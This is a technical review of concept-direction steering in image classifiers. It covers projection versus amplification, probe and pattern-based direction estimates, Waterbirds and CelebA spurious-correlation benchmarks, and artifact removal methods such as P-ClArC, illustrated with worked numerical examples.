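# Concept-direction steering in image classifiers under distribution shift and spurious correlations

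## What concept steering is and how its robustness is tested

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the label in a series of steps called layers. Each layer turns the previous layer's list of numbers into a new list, called the picture's *representation* at that layer. Concept steering changes this list while the network runs, moving it along a direction that corresponds to something a person would recognise, such as a water background, blond hair, or a ruler lying next to a mole. The remaining layers then run on the changed list. The weights the network learned in training stay the same.

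Concept steering is mainly used to repair mistakes that come from *spurious correlations*, which are links between an attribute and the label that hold in the training data but don't define the class. If nearly all the waterbirds in the training pictures sit on water, a water background will probably raise the score for "waterbird", and a duck in a forest may be classified as a landbird. Retraining the network takes time, and whoever runs it may not have the original data. If water backgrounds correspond to a direction in the representation, one could instead remove that direction and leave everything else unchanged. How useful this is depends on whether the prediction changes as expected, and whether it still does so for pictures unlike those used to find the direction.

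### Representation and head

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) splits the network in two at the layer of interest. The first part, the feature extractor, turns a picture into its representation h, and the second part, the model head, turns h into class scores. In the simplest case, the head is a single matrix of weights. *No Training Wheels* (Gupta, Sethi and Sethi, 2025) gives the formula for the vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches plus a class token, an extra entry that gathers information about the whole picture. The last step is logits = Wx, where x is the final representation of the class token, W has one row of weights per class, and the logits are the raw class scores. The model predicts the class with the highest score.

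With only two classes, a single row w is enough. The score is wᵀh, the sum of each number in h multiplied by its matching weight in w. A positive score gives one class and a negative score the other.

### Concepts as directions

Well before anyone steered a classifier, researchers had noticed that combinations of a network's internal numbers can carry meaning. They had seen this in word representations and image generators, and had used simple linear classifiers to read properties of a picture from a network's middle layers. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017, usually cited by its publication date of 2018) turned this into a general tool, the *concept activation vector*. To get a vector for "striped", one collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and records the representations at some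 layer. One then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of representations apart. The concept direction is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary, pointing toward the striped side. The pictures needn't come from the network's training data, and in some experiments Kim and colleagues used as few as 30 from a search engine. A common alternative is to take the average representation of pictures with the concept and subtract the average of those without it.

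Kim and colleagues used the vectors to measure how much the score for "zebra" would change if the representation moved a vanishingly small distance towards "striped", and reported the share of zebra pictures for which the score would rise. Two of their observations also matter for steering. First, a randomly chosen set of pictures yields a vector too, so they repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and kept only concepts whose scores were consistent. Second, related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, tend to give vectors that are far from perpendicular, so moving the representation along one also moves it along the other.

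### Two ways of moving a representation

Let v be a concept direction of length 1. Amplification adds a multiple of it:

h → h + αv

The number α is the strength, and a negative α reduces the concept. Projection subtracts whatever amount of v the representation contains:

h → h − (vᵀh)v

Here vᵀh is the component of h along v. The subtraction makes this component zero for every picture, because vᵀh − (vᵀh)(vᵀv) = 0 when v has length 1. Projection therefore suppresses the concept by a different amount in each picture, without requiring a choice of α. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) used projection in *SWORDBENCH*, a benchmark of steering methods, to avoid that choice, because too large an α degrades the model, each concept may need a different value, and the best value on one measure may not be the best on another. Gupta and colleagues apply the same formula and call it directional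 ablation.

One catch is that a component of zero doesn't always mean that the concept is absent. Suppose pictures without a ruler have a component of 3 along the ruler direction and pictures with a ruler have 5. Projection sends both to 0, so it shifts pictures that never contained a ruler by 3. (Zaigrajew and colleagues call the accuracy lost on such pictures collateral damage.)

### What happens at a linear head

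When the head is linear, the effect on the score follows from one line of algebra. Let the score be wᵀh + b, with b a constant. After amplification it is

wᵀ(h + αv) + b = (wᵀh + b) + α·wᵀv

Adding a multiple α of the unit concept vector v to an image's representation h changes the class score wᵀh by α·wᵀv, which is the same for every image. Projecting v out of h instead changes the score by −(vᵀh)(wᵀv), which depends on how much of the concept each image's representation contains.

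Rearranging the terms shows that amplifying every picture by the same α at this point is equivalent to adding α·wᵀv to b, which moves the threshold between the two classes. This can't change which of two pictures scores higher, so it can only trade errors on one class for errors on the other. Projection is equivalent to replacing w with w − (wᵀv)v, which can change which picture scores higher.

For example, suppose a classifier represents each image by two numbers, a for the bird (+1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird) and s for the background (+1 for water, −1 for land). Its score is a + 1.5s, where positive means "waterbird", so it gives the background more weight than the bird. A waterbird on land is (1, −1) and scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is wrong. The background direction is v = (0, 1), and projecting it out leaves only a, so the score becomes 1, which is correct.

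| Picture | Original score | Background removed | Background amplified, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 2.5 | 1 | 3.25 |
| Waterbird on land | −0.5 (wrong) | 1 | 0.25 |
| Landbird on water | 0.5 (wrong) | −1 | 1.25 (wrong) |
| Landbird on land | −2.5 | −1 | −1.75 |

Projection corrects both kinds of error. Amplification adds 0.75 to every score, which corrects the waterbird on land but pushes the landbird on water further into the wrong class. No value of α corrects both, because the waterbird on land needs α above 1/3 and the landbird on water needs α below −1/3.

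The example is clean because v runs exactly along s. In a real network, researchers have to estimate v from images, and Pahde and colleagues show that the estimate can diverge from the true direction. If it leans towards a, projection also removes some of the bird signal. The algebra can't reveal this error because it holds just as exactly for a v drawn at random. A score that moves by the computed amount is therefore no evidence that v represents the concept it is labelled with.

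### Why earlier layers give no such guarantee

A push applied further from the output passes through more computations before it reaches the score, and most of them aren't linear. A very common one, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to a value of 2 just before a ReLU raises its output by 1, but adding 1 to a value of −3 leaves the output at zero. The same push therefore has different effects on different pictures, and later layers compound the differences.

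In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) define consistency between concept vectors at different layers. Let f be the part of the network that maps the representation a₁ at one layer to the representation a₂ at a later one. Two concept vectors v₁ and v₂ are *consistent* across the layers if f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂ for every input, so that adding v₁ at the earlier layer always has the same effect as adding v₂ at the later one. They conclude that concept vectors do not in general meet this condition. The measure of Kim and colleagues does not resolve this, because it gives the slope of the score for a vanishingly small step, while flipping a decision takes a larger one.

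Transformers add a complication of their own. Each layer adds its output to its input, so part of a push travels onwards unchanged, but the later layers also take the altered numbers as input and compute something different from them. They can even make up for part of what an intervention removed, which researchers call the Hydra effect. Zaigrajew and colleagues cite it as a reason for steering only the final representation. (Even there the exact formula need not hold, because some of their heads are small networks with two layers.)

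There are still reasons to use an earlier layer. According to Pahde and colleagues, simple concepts such as colours and edges form in early layers and abstract ones such as "band-aid" form nearer the output, so the best layer depends on the concept. Early layers in a convolutional network, the older standard design for image models, also encode where things are in the image. Nicolson and colleagues built a vector for stripes on the left of the image, distinct from one for stripes in general. This is useful as a diagnostic, but it also means that a vector intended to represent stripes in general may depend on where the stripes are.

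### Waterbirds and CelebA

Two datasets recur throughout this work, and both are used as they are now because of *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019). They built the first, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Each image is labeled waterbird (seabirds and waterfowl) or landbird. The background matches the label for 95% of each kind of bird in the training set but only 50% in the test set, where it therefore can't help predict the label. The two labels and two backgrounds combine to give four *groups*, whose sizes are listed in both *ExMap* (2024) and the paper by Zaigrajew and colleagues.

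| Group | Training pictures | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

The Waterbirds test set splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds, but the four groups are not equal in size because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.5 to 1. *AIM* (2025) imprecisely describes the groups as equal. It also mentions a harsher version of Waterbirds in which the training correlation between bird and background is 100%. That version has no training pictures of waterbirds on land, so one can't find the background direction by comparing waterbirds on land with waterbirds on water.

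CelebA is a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Sagawa and colleagues, and later Gupta and colleagues, use hair colour (blond or dark) as the label and gender as the spurious attribute. Blond men are the rare group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures. Zaigrajew and colleagues' classifier instead predicts whether the person is male, and blond hair is one of the 39 other attributes whose directions they remove. Because gender is the spurious attribute in the first setup and the label in the second, results from the two aren't directly comparable.

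CelebA also differs from Waterbirds in how its test set reveals a model's reliance on a spurious correlation. Sagawa and colleagues could balance the Waterbirds test set because they made the images. For CelebA they kept the official split, in which blond men are about as rare in the test set as in training. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, count 180 blond men and 9,767 non-blond women in the test set. With 180 images, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so small improvements on that group may be due to chance.

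### Worst-group accuracy

Overall accuracy is a poor measure on such data. A program that answered "not blond" to every CelebA test picture would be right 87% of the time. Researchers therefore usually report *worst-group accuracy*, which is the lowest accuracy for any combination of label and spurious attribute. This program's worst-group accuracy would be zero, because it would be wrong on every picture of a blond person.

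Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on both datasets with standard training. On Waterbirds, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA, it was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group. The Waterbirds average weights the four groups by their share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures, so misclassifying four in ten of them lowers the average by less than half a percentage point. An unweighted average over the test pictures would be lower for the same network, so averages from different papers are hard to compare.

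The same networks classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group correctly. They had in effect memorised the exceptions, and their reliance on background or gender showed only on new images. A steering direction tested on the training set would therefore have had almost no errors to correct.

Retraining provides a baseline for steering. When Sagawa and colleagues trained the network to do well on its worst group, with a strong penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. That method needs a group label for every training image. Worst-group accuracy is also an incomplete measure because it is only the lowest of four group accuracies. It can rise while the other three fall, and the worst group may change after steering.

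### Four levels of transfer

"It works on new data" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is weak evidence for the next.

In the mildest test, researchers find the direction using one set of pictures and try it on new pictures from the same distribution. If it still works, it wasn't just a quirk of the first set. But a "water" direction could still be partly a "waterbird" direction, because water and waterbirds also tend to appear together in the new pictures.

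A test must keep the attributes but break the correlation to catch that, as the Waterbirds test set does. Vitry and colleagues vary the correlation using coloured handwritten digits, where colour is the spurious attribute. They extract concept directions from three versions of a held-out set: one with the training correlation between colour and digit, one with no correlation, and one that pairs the colours with different digits than in training.

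A third possibility is to change the dataset. *ConceptScope* (2025) describes the standard test for classifiers, which is to train on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and test on a newer collection of the same classes or on sketches of them. For concept directions, the most telling test is the step from synthetic to real pictures, because the whole style of the picture changes and the representation may move to a region where the old direction no longer represents the same concept. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that colour vectors from artificial images of a single coloured shape, with one exact shade per colour, could steer the perceived colour in real photographs. However, the test set had only 60 photographs, and the models were ones that combine images with text.

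Finally, the shift may differ in kind from the one the direction was meant to handle. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes three types: covariate shift, where the inputs change, as when a model trained on daytime pictures is used at night; label shift, where the classes become more or less frequent but each class looks the same; and concept shift, where the same inputs get different labels. Concept shift is unrelated to concept directions. By these definitions, the move from Waterbirds training to test is mostly a covariate shift, though a narrow one, because the mix of pictures changes but a duck is still a waterbird. It would be useful to know whether a direction for water backgrounds still removes water at night and whether it does harm there, but no one should expect it to make up for darkness.

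So far, the clearest evidence that success at one level doesn't guarantee success at another comes from language models. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compares two kinds of steering vector for tasks such as giving the antonym of a word. The first kind had the larger effect when the vector came from prompts in the same format as the test prompts. When the vector came from French or multiple-choice prompts, the second kind was more consistent, although its gains were smaller. The first kind could also carry over the format of the original prompts, so the model might give the antonym in French. Image classifiers may behave differently, but it would still be rash to assume that the direction with the largest effect on familiar data will also transfer best to new data.

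At every level, the test counts as a transfer test only if the direction, layer and strength are fixed before the new data come in. This is easy to get wrong with Waterbirds because its validation set, which people use to choose such settings, has balanced backgrounds like the test set. Sagawa and colleagues point this out and add that tuning would probably be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set. Choosing a steering layer on the balanced set uses data in which the correlation between bird type and background is broken, and a user with only the skewed training data wouldn't have such data.

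### What "predictable" requires

Steering is predictable if it moves the intended output in the intended direction, does so on most images, and leaves the other outputs unchanged. The average effect can hide a failure of the second condition. For example, a push that raises the score by 3 on half the images and lowers it by 1 on the other half has an average effect of +1. Amplification at a linear head changes the score of every class k by α·wₖᵀv, where wₖ is that class's row of weights, so a class keeps its score only if its weights are perpendicular to v. A two-class model has only one other score to check, but an ImageNet model with a thousand classes has 999, and a direction that raises "zebra" may also raise "tiger". Applying the same push along random directions shows how much of the change any disturbance of that size would have caused.

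## How the choice of example images and estimator changes the direction

Projection repaired the two-number classifier because the background direction was known exactly. In a real network we have to estimate the direction, and the estimate depends on the example images and the formula that turns their representations into a direction. To study the effect of the formula, Pahde and colleagues compared the *probe direction*, the weight vector of a linear classifier trained to detect the concept, with a regression-based alternative. They measured how well each matched the change in the representation when the concept appears in an image.

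### Why a probe's weights can point away from the concept

Training a probe means finding the weights that best separate images with the concept from images without it. Good weights capture the change that the concept causes and cancel other variation between images that would make the two groups harder to separate.

Suppose a layer has two neurons. A ruler in the image raises the first by 1 and does not change the second. Lighting adds the same amount n to both, and n varies from image to image. The representation is then (y + n, n), where y is 1 for images with a ruler and 0 for the rest. The first neuron alone detects rulers poorly because variation in n obscures the change in y. Subtracting the second neuron from the first gives y exactly, so the best probe has weights (1, −1), with the second weight serving only to cancel the effect of lighting. But adding a ruler moves the representation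 along (1, 0), which is 45 degrees from the probe's direction.

Steering by projecting out (1, −1) changes the ruler's contribution from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). Half of the ruler signal stays in the first neuron, and the other half moves into the second, which had none before.

Pahde and colleagues prove a more general version. They place the signal along the first axis, give each neuron independent noise of variance σ², and add noise of variance 1 along a line at an angle τ to the second axis. If the first weight is 1, the second weight that minimises the spread of the probe's output is

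−sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)

This is zero only if the line is parallel or perpendicular to the signal. At 45 degrees with σ² = 0.1, it is −0.83, close to the −1 of the ruler example. Both logistic regression and support vector machines (linear classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples) have been shown to favour the weights with the smaller spread.

Differences in scale between neurons cause a separate error. If one neuron's values become 1,000 times larger, so does the concept's effect on that neuron, but an unpenalised logistic regression needs only a thousandth of the old weight to produce the same output. The probe direction therefore turns away from the neuron in which the concept now has its largest effect. Normalising the neurons' values before fitting the probe helps, but according to the same paper, people often skip this step.

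### The pattern-based direction

The alternative reverses the regression. A probe predicts the concept label y from the representation h, whereas the pattern-based direction comes from predicting h from y, one neuron at a time:

hⱼ = pⱼy + cⱼ + error

Here j numbers the neurons and cⱼ is a constant. Least squares gives the slope pⱼ = Cov(hⱼ, y)/Var(y), and collecting the slopes of all neurons gives

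p = Cov(h, y)/Var(y)

The formula computes each neuron's slope separately, so it cannot use one neuron to cancel noise in another. In the ruler example, n varies independently of y, so the covariances are Var(y) and 0, and p is (1, 0), which is the correct direction.

For a yes-or-no label the formula becomes simpler still. Let y be 1 for a share q of the images and 0 for the rest, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average representations of the two sets. The overall average is qμ₁ + (1 − q)μ₀, so

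Cov(h, y) = qμ₁ − q[qμ₁ + (1 − q)μ₀] = q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The variance of y is q(1 − q), which cancels and leaves p = μ₁ − μ₀. The pattern-based direction is therefore the average representation of images with the concept minus the average of those without it. Using labels of +1 and −1 halves the vector's length but doesn't change its direction. Zaigrajew and colleagues list the pattern-based direction and the difference of averages as separate methods in their benchmark, together with FastCAV, which subtracts the average of all example images from the average of those with the concept. Given the same images, all three methods produce the same vector once it is scaled to length 1.

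The protection against noise depends on n being independent of y. If photographs with rulers were also brighter on average, Cov(n, y) would no longer be zero and p would include a component for lighting.

### Tests with timestamps, brightness and band-aids

Pahde and colleagues tested the estimators on three datasets in which they controlled the concept. The first, ISIC2019, contains 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight diagnostic classes, and they added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images. The second contains 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, which they sorted into five age groups, and they brightened 20% of the images in one group. The third came from FunnyBirds, a program that renders toy birds, and they gave each of ten classes a single defining part, such as a yellow beak of a particular shape. They also used band-aids, rulers and skin-marker lines, which occur naturally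 in ISIC2019, as concepts. The classifiers were VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, all convolutional networks.

When a concept is controlled, one can make pairs of images that differ only in that concept. The difference between the two representations is the direction in which the concept moves that particular image. The cosine similarity between this difference and the estimated direction (1 means parallel, 0 perpendicular), averaged over the pairs, measures how well the estimate aligns. In VGG16, the pattern-based direction aligned better than the support vector machine's direction at all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets. The support vector machine was still better at detecting the concept, as expected from how it is fitted. Rescaling the neurons improved its alignment, but the pattern-based direction still aligned better.

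Poor alignment can also make the effect of steering misleading. In one toy model, the classifier had weights w = (1, −1) and the concept added (1, 1) to the input, so adding the concept couldn't change the score. The pattern-based direction v correctly gave wᵀv = 0 at every noise angle tested, while the probe direction gave values that depended on the angle. Amplification along the probe direction would therefore have changed the score, suggesting that the classifier relied on a concept it ignored.

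They then used the directions to repair classifiers through retraining rather than steering. They fine-tuned each network for ten epochs with a penalty on the squared slope of its output along the concept direction. The table gives accuracy on test images that all carry the artifact, followed by accuracy on clean images before and after correction with the pattern-based direction.

| Network and artifact | Uncorrected | Best of four probes | Pattern | Clean images, before and after |
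|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, brightness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.78, 0.78 |
| VGG16, timestamp | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.82, 0.80 |
| ResNet18, brightness | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.76, 0.75 |
| ResNet18, timestamp | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.84, 0.76 |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.79, 0.74 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.87, 0.86 |

The pattern-based direction's lead in five of six rows is fairly convincing, because the standard errors are about 0.01 and picking the best of four probes after the fact favours the probes. The exception is ResNet18 with brightened X-rays, where Pahde and colleagues suspect that other useful signals correlate with the artifact direction. With the pattern-based direction, however, ResNet18 lost 8 percentage points on clean skin images and EfficientNet-B0 lost 5 on clean X-rays.

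The result was much weaker for real band-aids. On images with a pasted band-aid, the pattern-based correction raised VGG16 from 0.75 to 0.79, while the best probes reached 0.78. ResNet18 stayed at 0.79 with every direction, and EfficientNet-B0 fell from 0.82 to 0.79. According to the paper, these last two networks already hardly relied on band-aids, and the automatic masks used to cut out the band-aids were error-prone.

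### Generated pairs and dataset subsets

Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, varied the example images as well as the formula. For FunnyBirds they rendered 1,000 images with a green box in the scene and 1,000 without. For ISIC2019 they cut out reflections, bright spots from the lamp, and pasted them onto 1,000 clean photographs from the class in which reflections usually occur. They compared these generated pairs with the ordinary procedure, which takes the artifact images already in the dataset and contrasts them with a sample of artifact-free ones. These are the average cosine similarities for ResNet18:

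| Example images | Green box, pattern | Green box, probe | Reflection, pattern | Reflection, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pairs | 0.824 | 0.101 | 0.617 | 0.343 |
| Dataset subset | 0.563 | 0.042 | 0.469 | 0.328 |

If an artifact shifts a representation along a line that has cosine c with the estimated direction, projecting out that direction leaves √(1 − c²) of the shift's length. This is 57% for the best direction in the table (cosine 0.824), 79% for a cosine of 0.617, and 99% for the green box probe (cosine 0.101). The remainder matters only to the extent that the rest of the network responds to it.

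The top row somewhat overstates how well the pattern-based direction performs. For matched pairs, the difference between the two averages equals the average of the pair differences, and the directions are scored against those same differences, so a high score is partly due to the setup. The bottom row compares the formulas more fairly, and the pattern-based direction still scores higher there, at 0.563 versus 0.042 for the green box.

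Generated pairs are also flawed, because pasting something into an image covers part of it. Bareeva and colleagues show a green box that hides much of a bird's beak, so the difference between the two images includes the loss of the beak. They expect large sets of pairs to reduce this error. Averaging helps if the box covers different things in different images, but they fixed its position relative to the bird, so some of the error may be the same in every pair.

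The pattern-based direction doesn't always align better than the probe's. In EfficientNet-B0, when the example images were subsets of the dataset, the probe's direction aligned better for all three skin-image artifacts: 0.424 against 0.332 for reflections, 0.080 against −0.077 for band-aids, and 0.056 against −0.012 for skin markers. The values for band-aids and skin markers are so close to zero that neither direction is of much use. With generated image pairs, the pattern-based direction aligned better in every network and for every artifact.

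### What biased examples do to the direction

A dataset subset may give a worse direction partly because artifacts in real datasets accompany particular classes. We can calculate the consequences with the two-number example, where each image is (a, s), for bird and background, and its score is a + 1.5s. Suppose the two kinds of bird are equally common and the background matches the bird in 95% of images.

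We now contrast all water images with all land images. Of the water images, 95% show waterbirds, so the average of a is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 and the average representation is (0.9, 1). For the land images, it is (−0.9, −1). The difference is (1.8, 2), but the true background direction is (0, 2).

| Picture | Original score | Representation after projection | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 2.5 | (0.06, −0.05) | −0.02 (wrong) |
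| Waterbird on land | −0.5 (wrong) | (1.05, −0.94) | −0.37 (wrong) |
| Landbird on water | 0.5 (wrong) | (−1.05, 0.94) | 0.37 (wrong) |
| Landbird on land | −2.5 | (−0.06, 0.05) | 0.02 (wrong) |

All four combinations of bird and background are now misclassified, and accuracy on data like the training set falls from 95% to zero. The projection leaves only the quantity a − 0.9s. This is uncorrelated with the background in the training data, because the bird and background terms cancel on average, but it still depends on the background in any individual image. It is close to zero for the common images, in which a and s agree. The head's weight on it is proportional to 1 − 1.5 × 0.9, which is negative, so the predictions are reversed.

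A head with a weight of 1.1 on the background, instead of 1.5, would classify all four images correctly after the same projection, so the harm depends on the classifier as well as the direction. A real representation has hundreds of numbers, many of which may carry information about the bird, so total collapse is less likely than in this example. The collapse doesn't require equal class sizes. With the group counts of the Waterbirds training set, the direction is (1.67, 2), and all four images are still misclassified.

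A probe can do better than the mean difference on these images. With no noise, s alone predicts the background perfectly, and a least-squares probe gives the clean direction (0, 1). With independent noise of variance 0.1 on both numbers, the probe's direction leans 17 degrees towards the bird, compared with 42 degrees for the mean difference, and projecting it out corrects all four images. With variance 1, the lean grows to 37 degrees and the correction fails. The probe adjusts for everything else in the representation, which did harm in the ruler example but helps here because it includes adjusting for the bird. This may be why Zaigrajew and colleagues, whose benchmark covers many co-occurring concepts, found that a linear support vector machine did better on orthogonality.

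### Balanced and within-class examples

The contamination disappears if the examples no longer link the bird to the background. One way to remove the link is to average each of the four groups separately and weight those averages equally. The water average is then halfway between (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which is (0, 1), and the land average is (0, −1). Their difference is (0, 2).

Another option is to take both sets of example images from one class. Subtracting waterbirds on land from waterbirds on water gives (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), and landbirds give the same result. Projecting out either direction leaves only a, and the classifier gets all four images right. Generated pairs go further by also holding everything else in the image fixed.

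Both repairs need a class label and a concept label for every example, and they need examples of the rare combinations. The Waterbirds training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, so their average has a random error of about 13% of the spread between individual images (1/√56) in each dimension of the representation. The landbird contrast is somewhat less noisy because its smaller group has 184 images. It would be a good substitute if water shifted both kinds of bird in the same way. That is true in the example by construction but may not be in a network. Balancing by class also doesn't remove other features that are correlated with the concept. If the water photographs were brighter than the forest ones, the direction would include brightness even if the classes were perfectly balanced.

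### The argument that concept removal deletes task features

The contaminated mean difference damaged the bird signal because it averaged over biased examples. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe's direction can also be contaminated, even when the concept is easy to detect by itself.

The lemma assumes conditions that favour the probe. The representation splits into separate task features and concept features, and the concept features alone identify the concept with 100% accuracy. The probe maximises its margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. The lemma concerns the examples nearest to the boundary of a probe that uses only concept features. If the task features also separate those examples by concept, the probe with the largest margin will give the task features some weight.

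A background probe trained to maximize its margin can pick a direction that also encodes bird type. Suppose the first coordinate represents bird type and the second represents background, and the training set has four images: a waterbird on faint water (1, 1), a landbird on open sea (−1, 3), a landbird on sparse land (−1, −1) and a waterbird in dense forest (1, −3). The clean probe (0, 1) classifies every background correctly with a margin of 1. The probe (1, 1)/√2 also classifies them all correctly, but with a margin of √2 ≈ 1.41, so training selects it. Projecting out this direction sends both the waterbird on faint water and the landbird on sparse land to (0, 0), where no classifier head can distinguish them.

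Kumar and colleagues apply the lemma to *iterative nullspace projection*, which repeatedly trains a probe and projects its direction out of the representation. They prove that the first projection either mixes task and concept features or damages the task features while leaving the concept in place, and that later projections can't undo the harm. With enough rounds, the method can reduce the whole representation to zero.

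Their experiments used text. In one, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words. In two others, they removed the author's gender or race from representations of tweets. They began with classifiers that did not use the concept, because all the training examples shared one value of it, so a sound removal method should have changed nothing. On the contradiction task, the classifier ended up guessing at random at every nonzero level of correlation between label and concept. On the tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping the removal early did not solve the problem. In a synthetic dataset where label and concept agreed 80% of the time, changing the concept in the input moved the predicted probability by about 25% by the round in which task accuracy began to drop, more than it had before any removal.

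Not all of this carries over to image steering. Projecting once, as in the examples here, can't erase an entire representation, though the proof about the first projection still applies. That proof covers only probes, and the paper conjectures but does not prove that other methods built on probes fail in similar ways.

Their proposed check is that removing a concept from a classifier that doesn't use it shouldn't make the classifier start using it. This check is useful for any direction, however it was obtained. The contaminated direction (1.8, 2) fails it. Projecting out this direction changes the effective weights of a head that uses only the bird from (1, 0) to about (0.55, −0.50). The head still classifies all four images correctly, so accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, but the background weight is now almost as large in magnitude as the bird weight.

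### Later answers

Kumar and colleagues train a clean probe for their own measurements by using examples with a single task label, which is the within-class contrast again. They also recommend counterfactual pairs, which Bareeva and colleagues later built for images. Bareeva and colleagues suppress an artifact only in selected images, and one reason they give is that suppression can delete task features. Selecting images limits how many a bad direction can harm, but it doesn't improve the direction.

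Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, try to correct the direction itself. Using pattern-based directions for the 40 CelebA attributes, they found that attributes which often occur together, such as beard and moustache, had similar directions. In an image generator, adding the "necktie" direction to a face also added a moustache and glasses. Their remedy is to fit all the directions jointly, with a penalty for any pair that isn't perpendicular:

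loss = pattern loss + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

Each row of C is one concept direction, so CCᵀ contains the cosines between them, and the identity matrix I has zeros for every pair of different concepts. A very large α would give perpendicular directions with no relation to the concepts. In tests on VGG16, values of α between 0.0001 and 1 made the directions perpendicular, and each still detected its concept about as well as before, or slightly better on average.

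This would work in the two-number example because the true directions are perpendicular and the two estimates tilt toward each other by the same angle. The biased data give (2, 1.8) for the bird and (1.8, 2) for the background, and the closest perpendicular pair lies exactly along the two axes. But a network might well represent beards and moustaches by overlapping directions because they look alike, and making those directions perpendicular would introduce an error.

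Erogullari and colleagues also tested suppression. They trained VGG16 to recognise blond hair in CelebA after printing a timestamp on 40% of the blond images and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to half of the timestamped images and 10% of the rest, so the two tended to occur together. Projecting out the ordinary timestamp direction slightly improved accuracy when every test image had a timestamp, but sharply reduced it on clean images. Projecting out the perpendicular version worked well on both test sets.

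This is the most direct answer to the problem of deleted task features in images, but it comes from one network and one artificial artifact. The method also had unusually good information, since it used labels for the box and for all 40 attributes, including blond hair, the class that suppression might have damaged. The paper also judges whether a direction is still correct by how well it detects its concept. Pahde and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote this later paper, had found that probes detected concepts better than pattern-based directions did but pointed further from the true direction, so good detection doesn't guarantee good alignment.

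## Removing artifacts from skin-lesion and toy-bird classifiers

Some melanoma detectors are less likely to predict cancer when a picture contains a band-aid, because band-aids appeared only next to harmless lesions in their training pictures. A repair should cancel the band-aid's effect without changing how the detector processes other pictures. Plain projection can't be relied on for this, because it may also change how the detector processes pictures without a band-aid.

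In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) proposed a version of projection meant to leave the model's activations for such pictures unchanged. Clever Hans was a Berlin horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Researchers now use the name for models that reach the right answer using the wrong clue.

### Resetting a direction to its artifact-free value

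Their method, projective class artifact compensation or *P-ClArC*, changes a picture's representation a to

h(a) = a − vvᵀ(a − z⁻)

Here v is the artifact direction, scaled to length 1, and z⁻ is the *reference point*, the average representation of pictures without the artifact. The formula gives every picture the same component along v as that average. In the earlier ruler example, the component was 3 for pictures without a ruler and 5 for pictures with one. P-ClArC sets both to 3 instead of 0, so the representations of pictures without a ruler don't change.

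This works under two assumptions. Adding the artifact to a picture must move its representation along v, and all other concepts must lie in directions perpendicular to v. If both hold, only the artifact can change the component along v, so all artifact-free pictures have the same component. If their components instead range from 1 to 5 around an average of 3, the correction moves them all to 3 and erases whatever the variation represented.

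The reference point matters more than it may seem. With a linear head, the score after correction is

[w − (wᵀv)v]ᵀa + b + (wᵀv)(vᵀz⁻)

P-ClArC gives a the same weights as plain projection, and z⁻ only adds a constant, which moves the threshold between the classes. In the two-number waterbird classifier, the score was the bird number plus 1.5 times the background number, and with plain projection it classified all four kinds of picture correctly. If we treat water as the artifact and use land pictures for the reference point, P-ClArC sets every background number to −1. Waterbirds then score 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and landbirds score −2.5, so the classifier labels every bird a landbird.

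P-ClArC therefore suits classifiers that already do well on artifact-free pictures. Anders and colleagues illustrate it with such a classifier, a logistic regression in which the artifact occurs in only one of two classes. They note that even there the reference point leaves the boundary somewhat too close to the class with the artifact. Averaging over all pictures of that class, with and without the artifact, would move the boundary back towards the middle, they say. They also propose the reverse method, A-ClArC, which gives every picture the artifact's average value. A-ClArC needs retraining because the unmodified head would tend to assign every picture to the artifact's class.

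For several artifacts, Bareeva and colleagues put the k directions into the columns of a matrix V and use

h(a) = a − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(a − z⁻)

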